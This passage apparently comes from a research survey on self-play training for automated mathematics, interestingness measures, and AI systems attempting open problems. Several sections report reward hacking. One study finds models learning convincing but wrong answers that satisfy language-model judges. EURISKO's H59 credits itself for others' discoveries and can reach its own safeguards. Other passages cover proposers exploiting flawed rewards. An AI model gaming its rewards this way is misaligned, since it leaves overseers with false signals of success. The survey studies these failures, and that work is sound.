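Chauhan and colleagues also found that a correct answer key may not be enough to correct a solver's mistakes. Their loop, like STP's, trains only on tasks that the solver sometimes gets right. Because a second planted mistake almost always kept the solver from the right answer, almost no task that could have corrected it passed this filter. In one six-round run the mistake barely changed, and in another it began to weaken only after a slow start.

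The model's choice of tasks left a further gap, because in all but 4 of its 10,924 "at most" tasks, the limit was one of the numbers in the list. As the model learned to count the limit, it also began to count too many numbers when the limit was missing from the list. For example, it might count three numbers in the list 3, 5, 9 as at most 6, when only two are. By the third round, between 18% and 38% of its answers to such questions were too high. The researchers then asked the model for tasks in which the limit was missing, but none of the 2,061 tasks they could check were of that kind. The better answer key couldn't reveal the new mistake because the model wrote almost no tasks that would have exposed it.

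### Admitting problems and scoring answers

In these loops, a verifier both decides which problems enter training and scores the solver's answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two roles, using a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A filter, when switched on, admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward came either from Python or from agreement, the share of 16 sampled answers that matched its own. The proposer's reward used either Python's output or the proposer's own claimed answer.

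| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 71% | 0.2% |
| Python | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Its own claimed answer | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Its own claimed answer | Python | Not run | 0.6% |

The untrained model scored about 14%. With the filter, even a solver rewarded for agreement improved. Without the filter, every version collapsed, including the one that used Python for both rewards.

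That version failed because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output can vary between runs, for example because it depends on the arbitrary order in which Python stores a set. No answer to such a task is reliably right. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Unlike Absolute Zero's formula, it made no exception for tasks the solver never got right, so unpredictable programs earned high rewards.

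The solvers rewarded for agreement failed differently. Within about 200 training steps, their answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. Agreement was easier on bad tasks, so the solvers earned more reward on them than on good ones.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Without the filter, solvers scored against the true output reached 50% and 58%, close to the untrained model's 53%. Those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. So a language with definite answers prevents the first failure but not the second. Lean's statements are similarly definite, and its kernel also does the scoring.

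Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored tasks. When a looser filter let through 40% of the faulty tasks, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.4%.

### R-Zero: the majority's answer as the label

For questions in ordinary language, there may be no program to run. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

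$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The score is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match, and earns 1 for giving the most common answer.

This reward can be as high for an unclear question as for a hard one. Suppose the Challenger asks how many whole numbers lie between 1 and 10. Half the Solver's answers might be 8 and half 10, depending on whether it counts the endpoints, and the question would earn the full reward. Huang and colleagues argue that their filter removes many ambiguous questions because these tend to produce little agreement. But the filter only removes questions whose answers scatter widely, so it keeps those whose answers split evenly between two readings.

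The researchers checked the labels' accuracy on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct.

| Round | Accuracy of the majority labels | Score of the first-round Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |

The same Solver did worse on each new set, so the Challenger was producing harder problems. But the judge's labels also got worse as the problems became harder. Some of the measured decline may be due to GPT-4o, which also makes more mistakes on harder questions.

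The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 42.6% to 49.1% on mathematics benchmarks over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues think the falling label accuracy may be a bottleneck, but they did not test whether it caused the drop in scores.

Errors in the labels can also affect which questions come next, because the Solver trained on them determines the Challenger's reward. *False Frontiers* (2026) examines this feedback, which it calls "co-cheating", in agents that search for information.

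### Two methods called test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with majority labels on the questions it has to answer. The name is short for test-time reinforcement learning, and DeepMind's researchers also use it for AlphaProof's training on variants.

| | AlphaProof | TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | Variants generated around one target, and the target | The questions of a benchmark, without their answers |
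| What earns a reward | A proof that Lean accepts | The most common of 64 sampled answers |
| Result | A checked proof | An answer that may be wrong |

TTRL doesn't invent problems. *TTVS* (2026) describes a method between TTRL and systems that do. The method trains on variants of the test questions but takes its labels from a vote.

TTRL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American school competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. It did so even though the majority answer, which it uses as the label, was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, because when the label is wrong, most wrong answers differ from it and rightly earn 0.

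But that figure makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and of ten samples three give 20, one gives 12 and the rest give six different wrong numbers. The label is 20, and six of the ten rewards are correct because those six wrong answers get none. But only the three samples that answer 20 are rewarded, so training on this question makes the model more likely to give that wrong answer.

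The gain may come largely from the model learning to give its most common answer more consistently on questions where the majority vote was already right. Its final average score of 40.2% is close to its initial majority-vote score of 37%. That can't be the whole explanation, because on another competition a smaller model's average score ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score.

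Taking more samples doesn't correct a model's habitual mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a vote into chance variation, which shrinks with more samples, and bias in the model's most likely answer, which usually can't be detected without outside information. If a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote among 64 samples about four times in five, and a vote among 1,000 almost always. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such biases are especially likely in complex reasoning tasks. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) adds that voting can amplify errors when agreement is weak. R-Zero rewards its Challenger most for questions on which agreement is weak.

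### Rewards that rise while the answers stay wrong

Of the four judges, a language model is the easiest to satisfy without being right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of self-play against such judges, measured how often a judge accepted wrong answers to school mathematics problems before and after one round of training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

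Adding judges from other model families did not solve the problem. After training, judges from three families all accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, no judge had accepted the answer before training.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. The model's accuracy rose at first but dropped sharply with longer training, while its reward kept increasing. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training questions prevented the drop.

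Partial credit can mislead a solver even when a program does the scoring. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model predicting physical events scored higher the closer it came to the true outcome. On one type of task, it averaged 0.373 over 100 rounds without a single exact match, because it had learned to give safe guesses, such as objects that start at rest. A binary reward would have scored these guesses zero, but the model would then have had nothing to learn from.

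### Which of these faults would a proof checker prevent?

A proof checker would prevent the false labels. R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions became harder, whereas Lean checks proofs of difficult and easy theorems by the same rules. It rejects a faulty argument however neat it is, even if sixteen samples agree on it. Formal proving also has no close counterpart to the unpredictable programs that ruined the unfiltered runs, because a formal statement has a fixed meaning.

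Faults in the choice of problems would remain. If a conjecturer never generates a certain kind of statement, the prover gets no practice on it, just as the model that misread "at most" almost never encountered lists without the limit.

A proof checker also wouldn't filter out needlessly complicated conjectures like those Minimo produced, since their proofs are correct. It ensures that each success counted in the proposer's reward is real, but not that the problem was worth solving.

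## Can a program score whether a theorem is worth proving?

A reward based on difficulty can reward padded statements, so another approach is to score a statement's worth directly, separately from whether it is true. A rule or model that does this is called an interestingness measure. Programmers wrote such measures decades before provers learned from their own conjectures, and the early programs already had most of the problems that the newer proposals face.

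### AM's rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) invented concepts in elementary set theory and number theory. It started with 115 concepts, such as sets, and altered them to make new ones. One alteration gives a function the same input twice, which turns multiplication into squaring. Another inverts a function, which turns squaring into taking square roots. Colton, Bundy and Walsh give the fullest comparison of AM with its successors in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*.

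AM kept a list of up to 4,000 possible next tasks and always performed the one with the highest rating. The ratings came from 242 hand-written rules, which Lenat called heuristics. They included the following:

- A concept is dull if several attempts to find examples of it have produced few.
- A concept is interesting if all its examples share a property that few other things have.
- A concept is more interesting if AM has arrived at it in more than one way.
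- A combination of two functions is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither function has alone.

With these rules AM arrived at prime numbers and at highly composite numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number (12 has six). It also produced the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, as well as Goldbach's conjecture. AM checked conjectures against examples but could not prove them.

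AM's rules relied heavily on the user. Of the 43 that rated concepts, 33 rated a concept as interesting because related concepts were. The initial interest often came from the user, who could mark a concept as interesting by naming it. A run produced only about 170 new concepts, so a user who named division made AM much more likely to go on to count divisors and then notice the numbers with exactly two. Lenat wrote that AM's best examples needed a human developer to complete them.

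Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the techniques of Lenat's program AM "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. They used it as an example of AI research that builds striking programs without making the theory behind them clear. According to Colton and colleagues, Ritchie and Hanna also questioned the accuracy of Lenat's description, and Lenat published a reply.

Because of this obscurity, AM's discoveries are weak evidence that its ratings worked. Lenat gave a different explanation for them in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and he argued that Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to those programs often produced meaningful concepts. If so, AM would have had good concepts to choose from even if its ratings were poor. He also thought that AM's rediscovery of arithmetic meant little, because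 AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection in which items can repeat, such as the prime factors of 12 (2, 2 and 3).

### The rule that gave itself credit

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute AM's limits to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. EURISKO was meant to fix this by treating heuristics as concepts it could alter, test and rate. Each concept had a number called its Worth. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the maximum Worth was 1,000, and the Worth of one weapon in a war game EURISKO played fell from 500 to 100 as the weapon proved less useful.

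One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, labelled H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see what it was doing so well, so he monitored it. Whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its Worth rose because of conjectures it had not found. On Lenat's account, it left the other rules' names on the list.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify.

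In the war game, Lenat wanted EURISKO to exploit loopholes. It designed a fleet for a 1981 tournament whose rules filled some 200 pages. Under those rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The fleet won the tournament. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, since he had been removing bad heuristics every morning.

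In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, which Lenat says human inspection confirmed. The program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

### Does a new conjecture add anything?

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti looks for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, such as the number of nodes or the chromatic number, which is the fewest colours needed to colour the nodes so that linked nodes always differ. It conjectures that one sum of these numbers never exceeds another and checks this on a stored collection of graphs. Fajtlowicz sets aside the conjectures he can easily prove and circulates promising ones to other mathematicians.

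A test called the Dalmatian heuristic decides whether a conjecture adds anything to the earlier ones. Suppose Graffiti has already proposed the upper bounds $r_1,r_2,\dots$ for some quantity $p$. A new bound $q$ passes if there is at least one stored graph $G_0$ with

$$q(G_0)<\min_i r_i(G_0).$$

For example, suppose Graffiti has conjectured that the chromatic number is at most the number of nodes. It then considers a new bound, one more than the largest number of links at any node. For a chain of five nodes, the old bound is 5 and the new one is 3, so the new conjecture passes. If Graffiti next considers one more than the total number of links, that bound is also true, but it is never tighter than the previous one because no node has more links than the whole graph. Graffiti therefore discards it.

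The test measures novelty and relies on the stored graphs to catch errors. A false bound that is far too low will pass easily if none of the stored graphs refutes it. When someone finds a counterexample, Graffiti adds it to the collection, so later conjectures must hold for that graph too.

Graffiti had more influence on mathematics than the other early programs. Colton and colleagues count more than 60 papers in graph theory that investigate its conjectures. They attribute part of this success to the form of the conjectures, since many of the quantities take a long time to calculate and graph theorists can use bounds on them. Fajtlowicz also supplied quantities that graph theorists already cared about, so people had settled much of the question of importance before the program ran.

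### What the early programs counted as interesting

Simon Colton's program HR (1997) invents concepts and makes conjectures in areas such as group theory and number theory. It passes each conjecture to an automated prover, Otter. If Otter fails, another program, MACE, searches for a counterexample. HR rates a concept by a weighted sum of measures, and the user chooses the weights.

When HR conjectures that two definitions are equivalent, it also scores how surprising the conjecture is. The score is the proportion of the concepts used to build the definitions that appear in only one of them. If one definition uses concepts A, B and C and the other uses C and D, three of the four concepts appear in only one, so the score is 0.75. When Otter finds a proof, HR uses the proof's length as a sign of difficulty and adjusts the ratings of the concepts involved.

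HR identified 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences. According to one of HR's theorems, if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of its divisors. For instance, 16 has five divisors, which add up to 31. Absence from the encyclopedia is a much lower standard than importance.

Colton, Bundy and Walsh compared five such programs and found six common grounds for calling something interesting.

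| Ground | How a program might measure it |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | No stored example contradicts the conjecture |
| Novelty | It does not repeat or follow from an earlier result |
| Surprise | Two definitions that look different turn out to agree |
| Applicability | The share of stored examples to which a concept applies |
| Comprehensibility | The number of steps needed to construct a concept |
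| Utility | It serves a task or topic that the user has chosen |

Programs can use the same measurement in opposite ways. One program might rate the concept of an even prime as dull because it has only one example, 2, while another might rate it as interesting because having one example leads to the conjecture that there are no others.

The programs also have to rate a concept almost as soon as they invent it, while mathematicians may take centuries to find uses for it. Colton and colleagues remark that Fermat's Last Theorem could easily have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had been simpler to prove.

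### Scoring theorems by how much they compress

More recent proposals try to derive a theorem's worth from a single principle. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Whitammer, 2024) centers on the idea that a good set of theorems is short and lies close to many other provable statements. A new theorem is useful if adding it to the set makes many more statements provable in a few steps.

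The essay states this in words. One simple way to write it as a formula starts with a collection $M$ of provable statements and a set of axioms and theorems $T$. If $N_k(T)$ is the number of statements in $M$ that someone can prove from $T$ in at most $k$ steps, and $L(T)$ is the length of $T$ in symbols, then

$$V_k(T)=\frac{N_k(T)}{L(T)}.$$

Let $M$ be the ten statements 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, and so on up to 0 + 9 = 9. The axioms are the two rules for addition from Minimo's example, $n+0=n$ and $n+S(m)=S(n+m)$, which total 18 symbols. Each use of an axiom or theorem counts as one step, and a proof can have at most three steps. Proving $0+n=n$ from the axioms alone takes $n+1$ steps, so only the first three statements can be proved.

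| Theorem added to the axioms | Statements within three steps | Total length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 18 | 0.17 |
| 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 | 23 | 0.13 |
| 0 + 5 = 5 | 6 | 23 | 0.26 |
| 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 and so on up to 0 + 9 = 9 | 10 | 59 | 0.17 |
| 0 + m = m for every m | 10 | 23 | 0.43 |

The general theorem scores highest, and the obvious fact 0 + 0 = 0 lowers the score. The theorem 0 + 5 = 5 does fairly well because it also brings 0 + 6 = 6 and 0 + 7 = 7 within reach. The long statement joined by "and" gains nothing because it is about as long as its parts combined, a point Bengio and Whitammer also make about conjunctions. Joining statements with "and" therefore doesn't raise this score, whereas rewards based on difficulty don't catch that trick.

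However, the result depends on $M$. If $M$ contained ten thousand statements of the form $0+n=n$, the general theorem would look about a thousand times as valuable as it does here. There are infinitely many provable statements, so somebody has to decide how much each kind counts. Bengio and Whitammer acknowledge that the full objective takes too much computation to evaluate, and suggest approximating it by how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem.

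They also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising. Before anyone has a proof, a program can measure the expected surprise from its estimate $p$ that the statement is true:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This score is 1 when the program assigns $p=0.5$ and about 0.08 at 99% confidence. But a pointless question can also score high. Whether the trillionth-trillionth digit of π is even would probably score close to 1 for any program that hadn't calculated it.

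Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal partly avoids this problem. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, suggests rewarding an agent for improving its ability to compress what it has seen. In its simplest form the reward is

$$r=C_{\text{old}}(h)-C_{\text{new}}(h),$$

where $h$ is everything the agent has observed and $C$ is the length of its compressed record before and after learning. In the toy example, writing out the ten statements takes 50 symbols. Suppose the rule $0+m=m$ and a note of the range of $m$ take 13. Discovering the rule then earns 37. Seeing 0 + 10 = 10 afterwards earns almost nothing, because the rule already covers it. Fair coin tosses earn nothing either, however surprising each one is, because the agent never gets better at compressing them.

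The same principle would reward discoveries in any field, and *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) applies it to music and jokes as well as science. Because the reward also depends on the learner, a theorem that every mathematician knows would earn a beginner as much as a new one. The reward therefore measures what is interesting to learn next and is a poor guide to what is worth adding to mathematics.

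### Does the mathematics people like compress well?

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on mathlib in *Compression is all you need*. They argue that the mathematics people value is the small part of all possible mathematics that layers of definitions make much shorter to write. For example, writing 999 as a row of ones takes 999 symbols, but adding symbols for ten and a hundred reduces this to 27: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones.

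The researchers measured the length of each item in mathlib as written, and again after expanding every definition and theorem it mentions down to the most basic terms. An item's depth is the number of layers in this expansion. The typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at depths up to 300, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest expansion had about $10^{104}$ basic terms.

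Most possible theorems probably don't compress like this. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of a theorem that no assignment of true and false values satisfies some arbitrary logical formula. Computer scientists believe that for typical formulas of this kind, a proof has to work through an exponential number of cases, and that no definition can shorten it.

The test shows that a library people built is highly compressible. Showing that compression distinguishes interesting theorems would require a comparison with a library of correct but dull ones, and dull theorems can compress extremely well. One entry in mathlib is an abbreviation seven tokens long that expands to about $10^{48}$ basic terms. Its compression ratio is enormous because it refers to something complicated, though the entry itself adds little.

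Aksenov and colleagues recognise that such entries contribute little and suggest removing the ones that other entries rarely use. They also propose a refinement based on PageRank, which ranks a web page by the ranks of the pages linking to it. Under this refinement, a theorem would score well if other valuable theorems depended on it.

### Evolving a measure by program search

The programs and formulas described so far all use measures that people devised. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, use a search to find the measure. They built an environment called FERMAT in which a program starts with a few definitions and repeatedly chooses an action. Nine kinds of action make new definitions, four make conjectures, and others try to prove or disprove a conjecture. The prover for number theory is Z3, an existing automatic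 tool, and the researchers wrote their own for finite fields.

An interestingness measure in this system is a short Python program that scores each new definition or statement given everything discovered so far. The scores guide which action comes next. The search for a good measure, called EvoAbstract, works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best measures found so far and writes new ones.
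2. Each new measure guides FERMAT through 16 attempts to build a theory.
3. The measure's score is the average reward from those attempts. An attempt earns 1 for each item it reaches on a fixed list of known mathematics and nothing for anything else.
4. Every eight rounds, a language model picks out reusable pieces of the best programs, and later measures can call on them.

The search runs for 64 rounds with four separate populations of measures. The researchers compiled the lists. For number theory, they took 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, ranging from basic properties to Goldbach's conjecture. They listed another 67 for the finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work.

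The table gives the average number of listed items rediscovered per attempt. The researchers tried two starting points in number theory, one with only zero, the successor function and equality, and one that also included addition, multiplication and divisibility.

| Measure guiding the program | Number theory, minimal start | Number theory, with arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
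| None (random actions) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility, as in HR | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Programs by GPT-4o, no evolution | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolution without reusable pieces | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolving the measures clearly helped, especially when the program already had arithmetic. The project's main innovation, its reusable pieces, showed no clear benefit. The version without them, equivalent to an earlier method called FunSearch, did better from two of the three starting points. EvoAbstract, which uses the pieces, led from the third, but its lead was small compared with the variation between its four runs (standard deviation 10.5). Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the pieces keep the search within familiar patterns.

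The novelty comparison may be unfair to HR. HR gives a concept a higher novelty score when fewer other concepts have the same examples. The formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print for this baseline instead gives higher scores to concepts that resemble many others. If their code follows the printed formula, that would help explain why novelty did no better than chance. Comprehensibility, the strongest of HR's measures, does not have this problem.

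Some of HR's ideas reappeared in the evolved measures, such as the balance between examples and non-examples. The measures also included new ideas, such as scoring a concept by the variety of rules used to build it. Using these measures, the program reached divisibility, powers and prime numbers. But some measures gave too much weight to equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements. The program also struggled to find the listed conjectures, and by the time it discovered prime numbers, it had accumulated so much other material that it could do little with them.

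A larger limitation is that the system gives no credit for a new and important theorem, because the textbook doesn't contain it. The search finds a measure that is good at recreating known mathematics, and even that is still hard, since no attempt recreated more than 24 of the 180 items on the list. A useful further test would be to evolve a measure in one field and see how well it rediscovers the mathematics of another.

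### Can an optimiser cheat on usefulness?

Each of these scores is a proxy for something nobody has defined, and a system that searches hard enough will find statements that score well but are worthless. H59 got a high Worth in EURISKO this way, and mathlib's abbreviations score well on the compression ratio by accident. Chen and Li's diversity measure has the same weakness.

The risk grows as a program searches more. Suppose one statement in a million is dull but gets a top score. A run of AM, with 170 new concepts, would have about a 0.02% chance of producing one. STP wrote 3.6 million conjectures, so it would produce about three or four on average. If the score were also its training reward, it would learn to write more of them. The old programs' measures may have looked better than they were because the searches were too short to expose their flaws.

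The best reply is that usefulness, unlike beauty or surprise, leaves evidence that a program can check. A program can list the lemmas used in an accepted proof, as STP does when it requires a conjecture's proof to use a particular lemma. If the prover can't change the part of the system that records this, as in Lenat's repair, a lemma can't get credit for a proof that doesn't use it.

A score that counts uses is still easy to manipulate when the system also writes the later theorems. The system could state one trivial lemma and then a thousand trivial theorems that cite it. PageRank reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In its usual form, each item starts with a small base score and passes on 85% of its score to the items it cites. If the thousand theorems cite only the lemma, the lemma ends up with 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times the base score.

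A stronger test uses target theorems that the system neither wrote nor trained on. The prover attempts them twice with the same computing budget, once with the new lemma and once without. The lemma's value is the number of additional targets proved with it. A conjecturer can't raise this score by padding statements or by writing trivial theorems that cite its lemma. Bengio and Whitammer suggest using a held-out part of mathlib for a related purpose, to test whether a learner can predict which statements are provable.

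The test takes a lot of compute because each candidate lemma needs its own set of proof attempts, and a small benefit would be hard to distinguish from luck. Some research systems instead ask a language model to pick out the promising results. This takes less compute, but the system can again learn in training to produce whatever that model rates highly. Using the same targets repeatedly would also let the system tailor its lemmas to them, so someone would have to keep supplying new targets.

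It also measures only usefulness for the chosen targets. A lemma that opens up a new field would score zero if none of the targets belonged to that field. A theorem that people value for its own sake can also score badly, because few later proofs may need it. Bengio and Whitammer point out that work on Fermat's Last Theorem led to modern algebraic number theory, which means that much of the value lay in what mathematicians developed while trying to prove it. Conversely, 0 + m = m would score very well on almost any set of arithmetic targets, although mathematicians would not consider it deep.

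## Who chooses the problems in AI systems that do research mathematics?

A program that measures how useful a lemma is needs targets from outside itself. Somebody has to pick those targets, and somebody also has to pick the problems for systems that attempt open research questions. In 2026 most of these systems worked on questions that mathematicians had already published, which some found in the literature themselves and others received as a list. A few wrote the statement they went on to prove, but on a subject that people had given them.

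### From a field to 77 results

Researchers give FAR a field of study instead of a problem, and it searches the literature for open questions, according to the news site Techno-Science. The researchers tried it on combinatorics, the study of arrangements and discrete structures, because they know that field well enough to check the answers.

| Stage of the combinatorics trial | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
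|---|---|---|
| Papers scanned | 51,110 | |
| Papers related to the field | 5,245 | 10% |
| Conjectures and possible open problems found in them | 6,453 | About 1.2 per paper |
| Problems still open after a check of their status | 4,717 | 73% |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 | 22% |
| Answers that other AI agents accepted | 598 | 57% |
| Results interesting enough to show mathematicians | 77 | 13% |
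| Results that the researchers examined | 15 | 19% |

The status check is needed because a later paper may have answered a question. FAR attempts every problem that passes, without first comparing them as a mathematician does before spending a year on one. Three independent checks then look for errors in the answers presented as new, and a final stage selects among the accepted answers, dropping about seven in eight as not interesting enough.

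The researchers found all 15 results correct, although another mathematician had obtained one of them a few months earlier. They had picked results they considered particularly interesting, so the 15 are not a random sample of the 77. Even if they were, finding no errors would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to 18% among the 77. It would also not show how many of the 521 accepted answers that the final stage dropped were correct.

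FAR's searches missed the earlier proof of that one result. Other systems also have difficulty deciding whether a problem is open. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, had labelled 2,261 of them as open. GPT-5.4 rechecked those conjectures and rejected 337, or 15%. A system that trusts such labels will sometimes waste computation on a settled question and report the answer as a discovery.

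*Bolzano* (2026) describes a design close to FAR's. Domain experts checked the first eight problems the system solved and sometimes supplied strategy. To scale up the project, people then chose four collections of papers, including new preprints on combinatorics and algorithms and the papers that a leading computer science conference accepted for 2026. A language model extracted the open problems, added the definitions needed to understand each one, and checked that neither the paper nor later work had solved it. Every problem gets a fixed budget. The system keeps counterexamples and partial advances as well as full proofs, and people look mainly at the most promising results.

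*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) applies a similar pipeline to Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. A program marks passages for an agent to read, and the agent then makes the mathematical choices. Its instructions rank full proofs and counterexamples above substantial partial results. The pipeline keeps a record of failed attempts, stops parallel agents from repeating each other's work, and sends the results to human reviewers.

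All of these systems choose among questions that people wrote in papers, so they can't choose a question that no mathematician thought of or considered worth publishing.

### OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems

OpenAI's research results in 2026 came from problems that people had posed. In February the company ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten problems that *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as lemmas from the current research of eleven mathematicians. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before those mathematicians solved them.

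OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, presents a selection of results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. An early version of GPT-6 Astra produced them, and all ten came with Lean proofs. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

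On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed the problems during an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the notice that accompanied the release, does not explain who compiled the list of problems or how the company judged significance. It gives the average computing used per result, which equals about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

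The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each about one problem or a group of related results. A Bulgarian news report, Taralej's *Изкуственият интелект започва сам да създава нова математика*, gives 377 results, which is probably another count of the same families. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the families, including one numbered 376, so the numbering must have gaps.

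*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) divides 372 by 4,000 to get a success rate of about 9%, well below the 45% that it attributes to an earlier OpenAI announcement. But OpenAI selected the 372, so the true rate is higher if the model also solved problems that the company thought minor. The rate falls to about 6% if only full solutions count, because OpenAI claims these for only 63% of the 372 (about 234) and special cases for another 27%.

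Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. At that price a company can attempt every problem on a long list instead of choosing among them beforehand. The harder choice is which answers mathematicians should spend time on. They also count 90 of the results among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models drew up that ranking.

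### Who supplied the ideas, and who has checked them?

A person who writes a useful hint into a prompt has done part of the proof, so the prompts help show who chose the intermediate steps. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the others, the claim that the model found its own route depends on OpenAI's word. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

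OpenAI also says that some results did not come from the standard procedure. One is the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Another is the company's earlier Navier–Stokes result, for which it used a large swarm of agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

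By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. They report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. They think a mismatch is unlikely for the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition.

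Xie's sample shows how a Lean label can mislead. Of the 38 prominent families, 19 carried a label for a formalised main result, but Xie compiled none of the Lean code. In five others, the formalisation covered only a companion result. Some proofs also depend on others in the release. For example, the model's argument that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions relies on two OpenAI manuscripts that nobody has confirmed.

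According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, about half of the release was unverified when it came out. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia.

### A list that the developers can't change

Published successes are hard to compare when each developer picks its own problems. Paul Erdős's open questions are a good example, because a public database lists them and many AI systems have tried them. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia worked through 700, and its developers counted 13 as addressed. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 in 700 as a success rate. For eight of the 13, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature, and although the database labeled all 700 problems "open", nobody had checked each one. On a public wiki of AI work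 on these problems, entries with significant human involvement outnumber those for AI working alone by about two to one.

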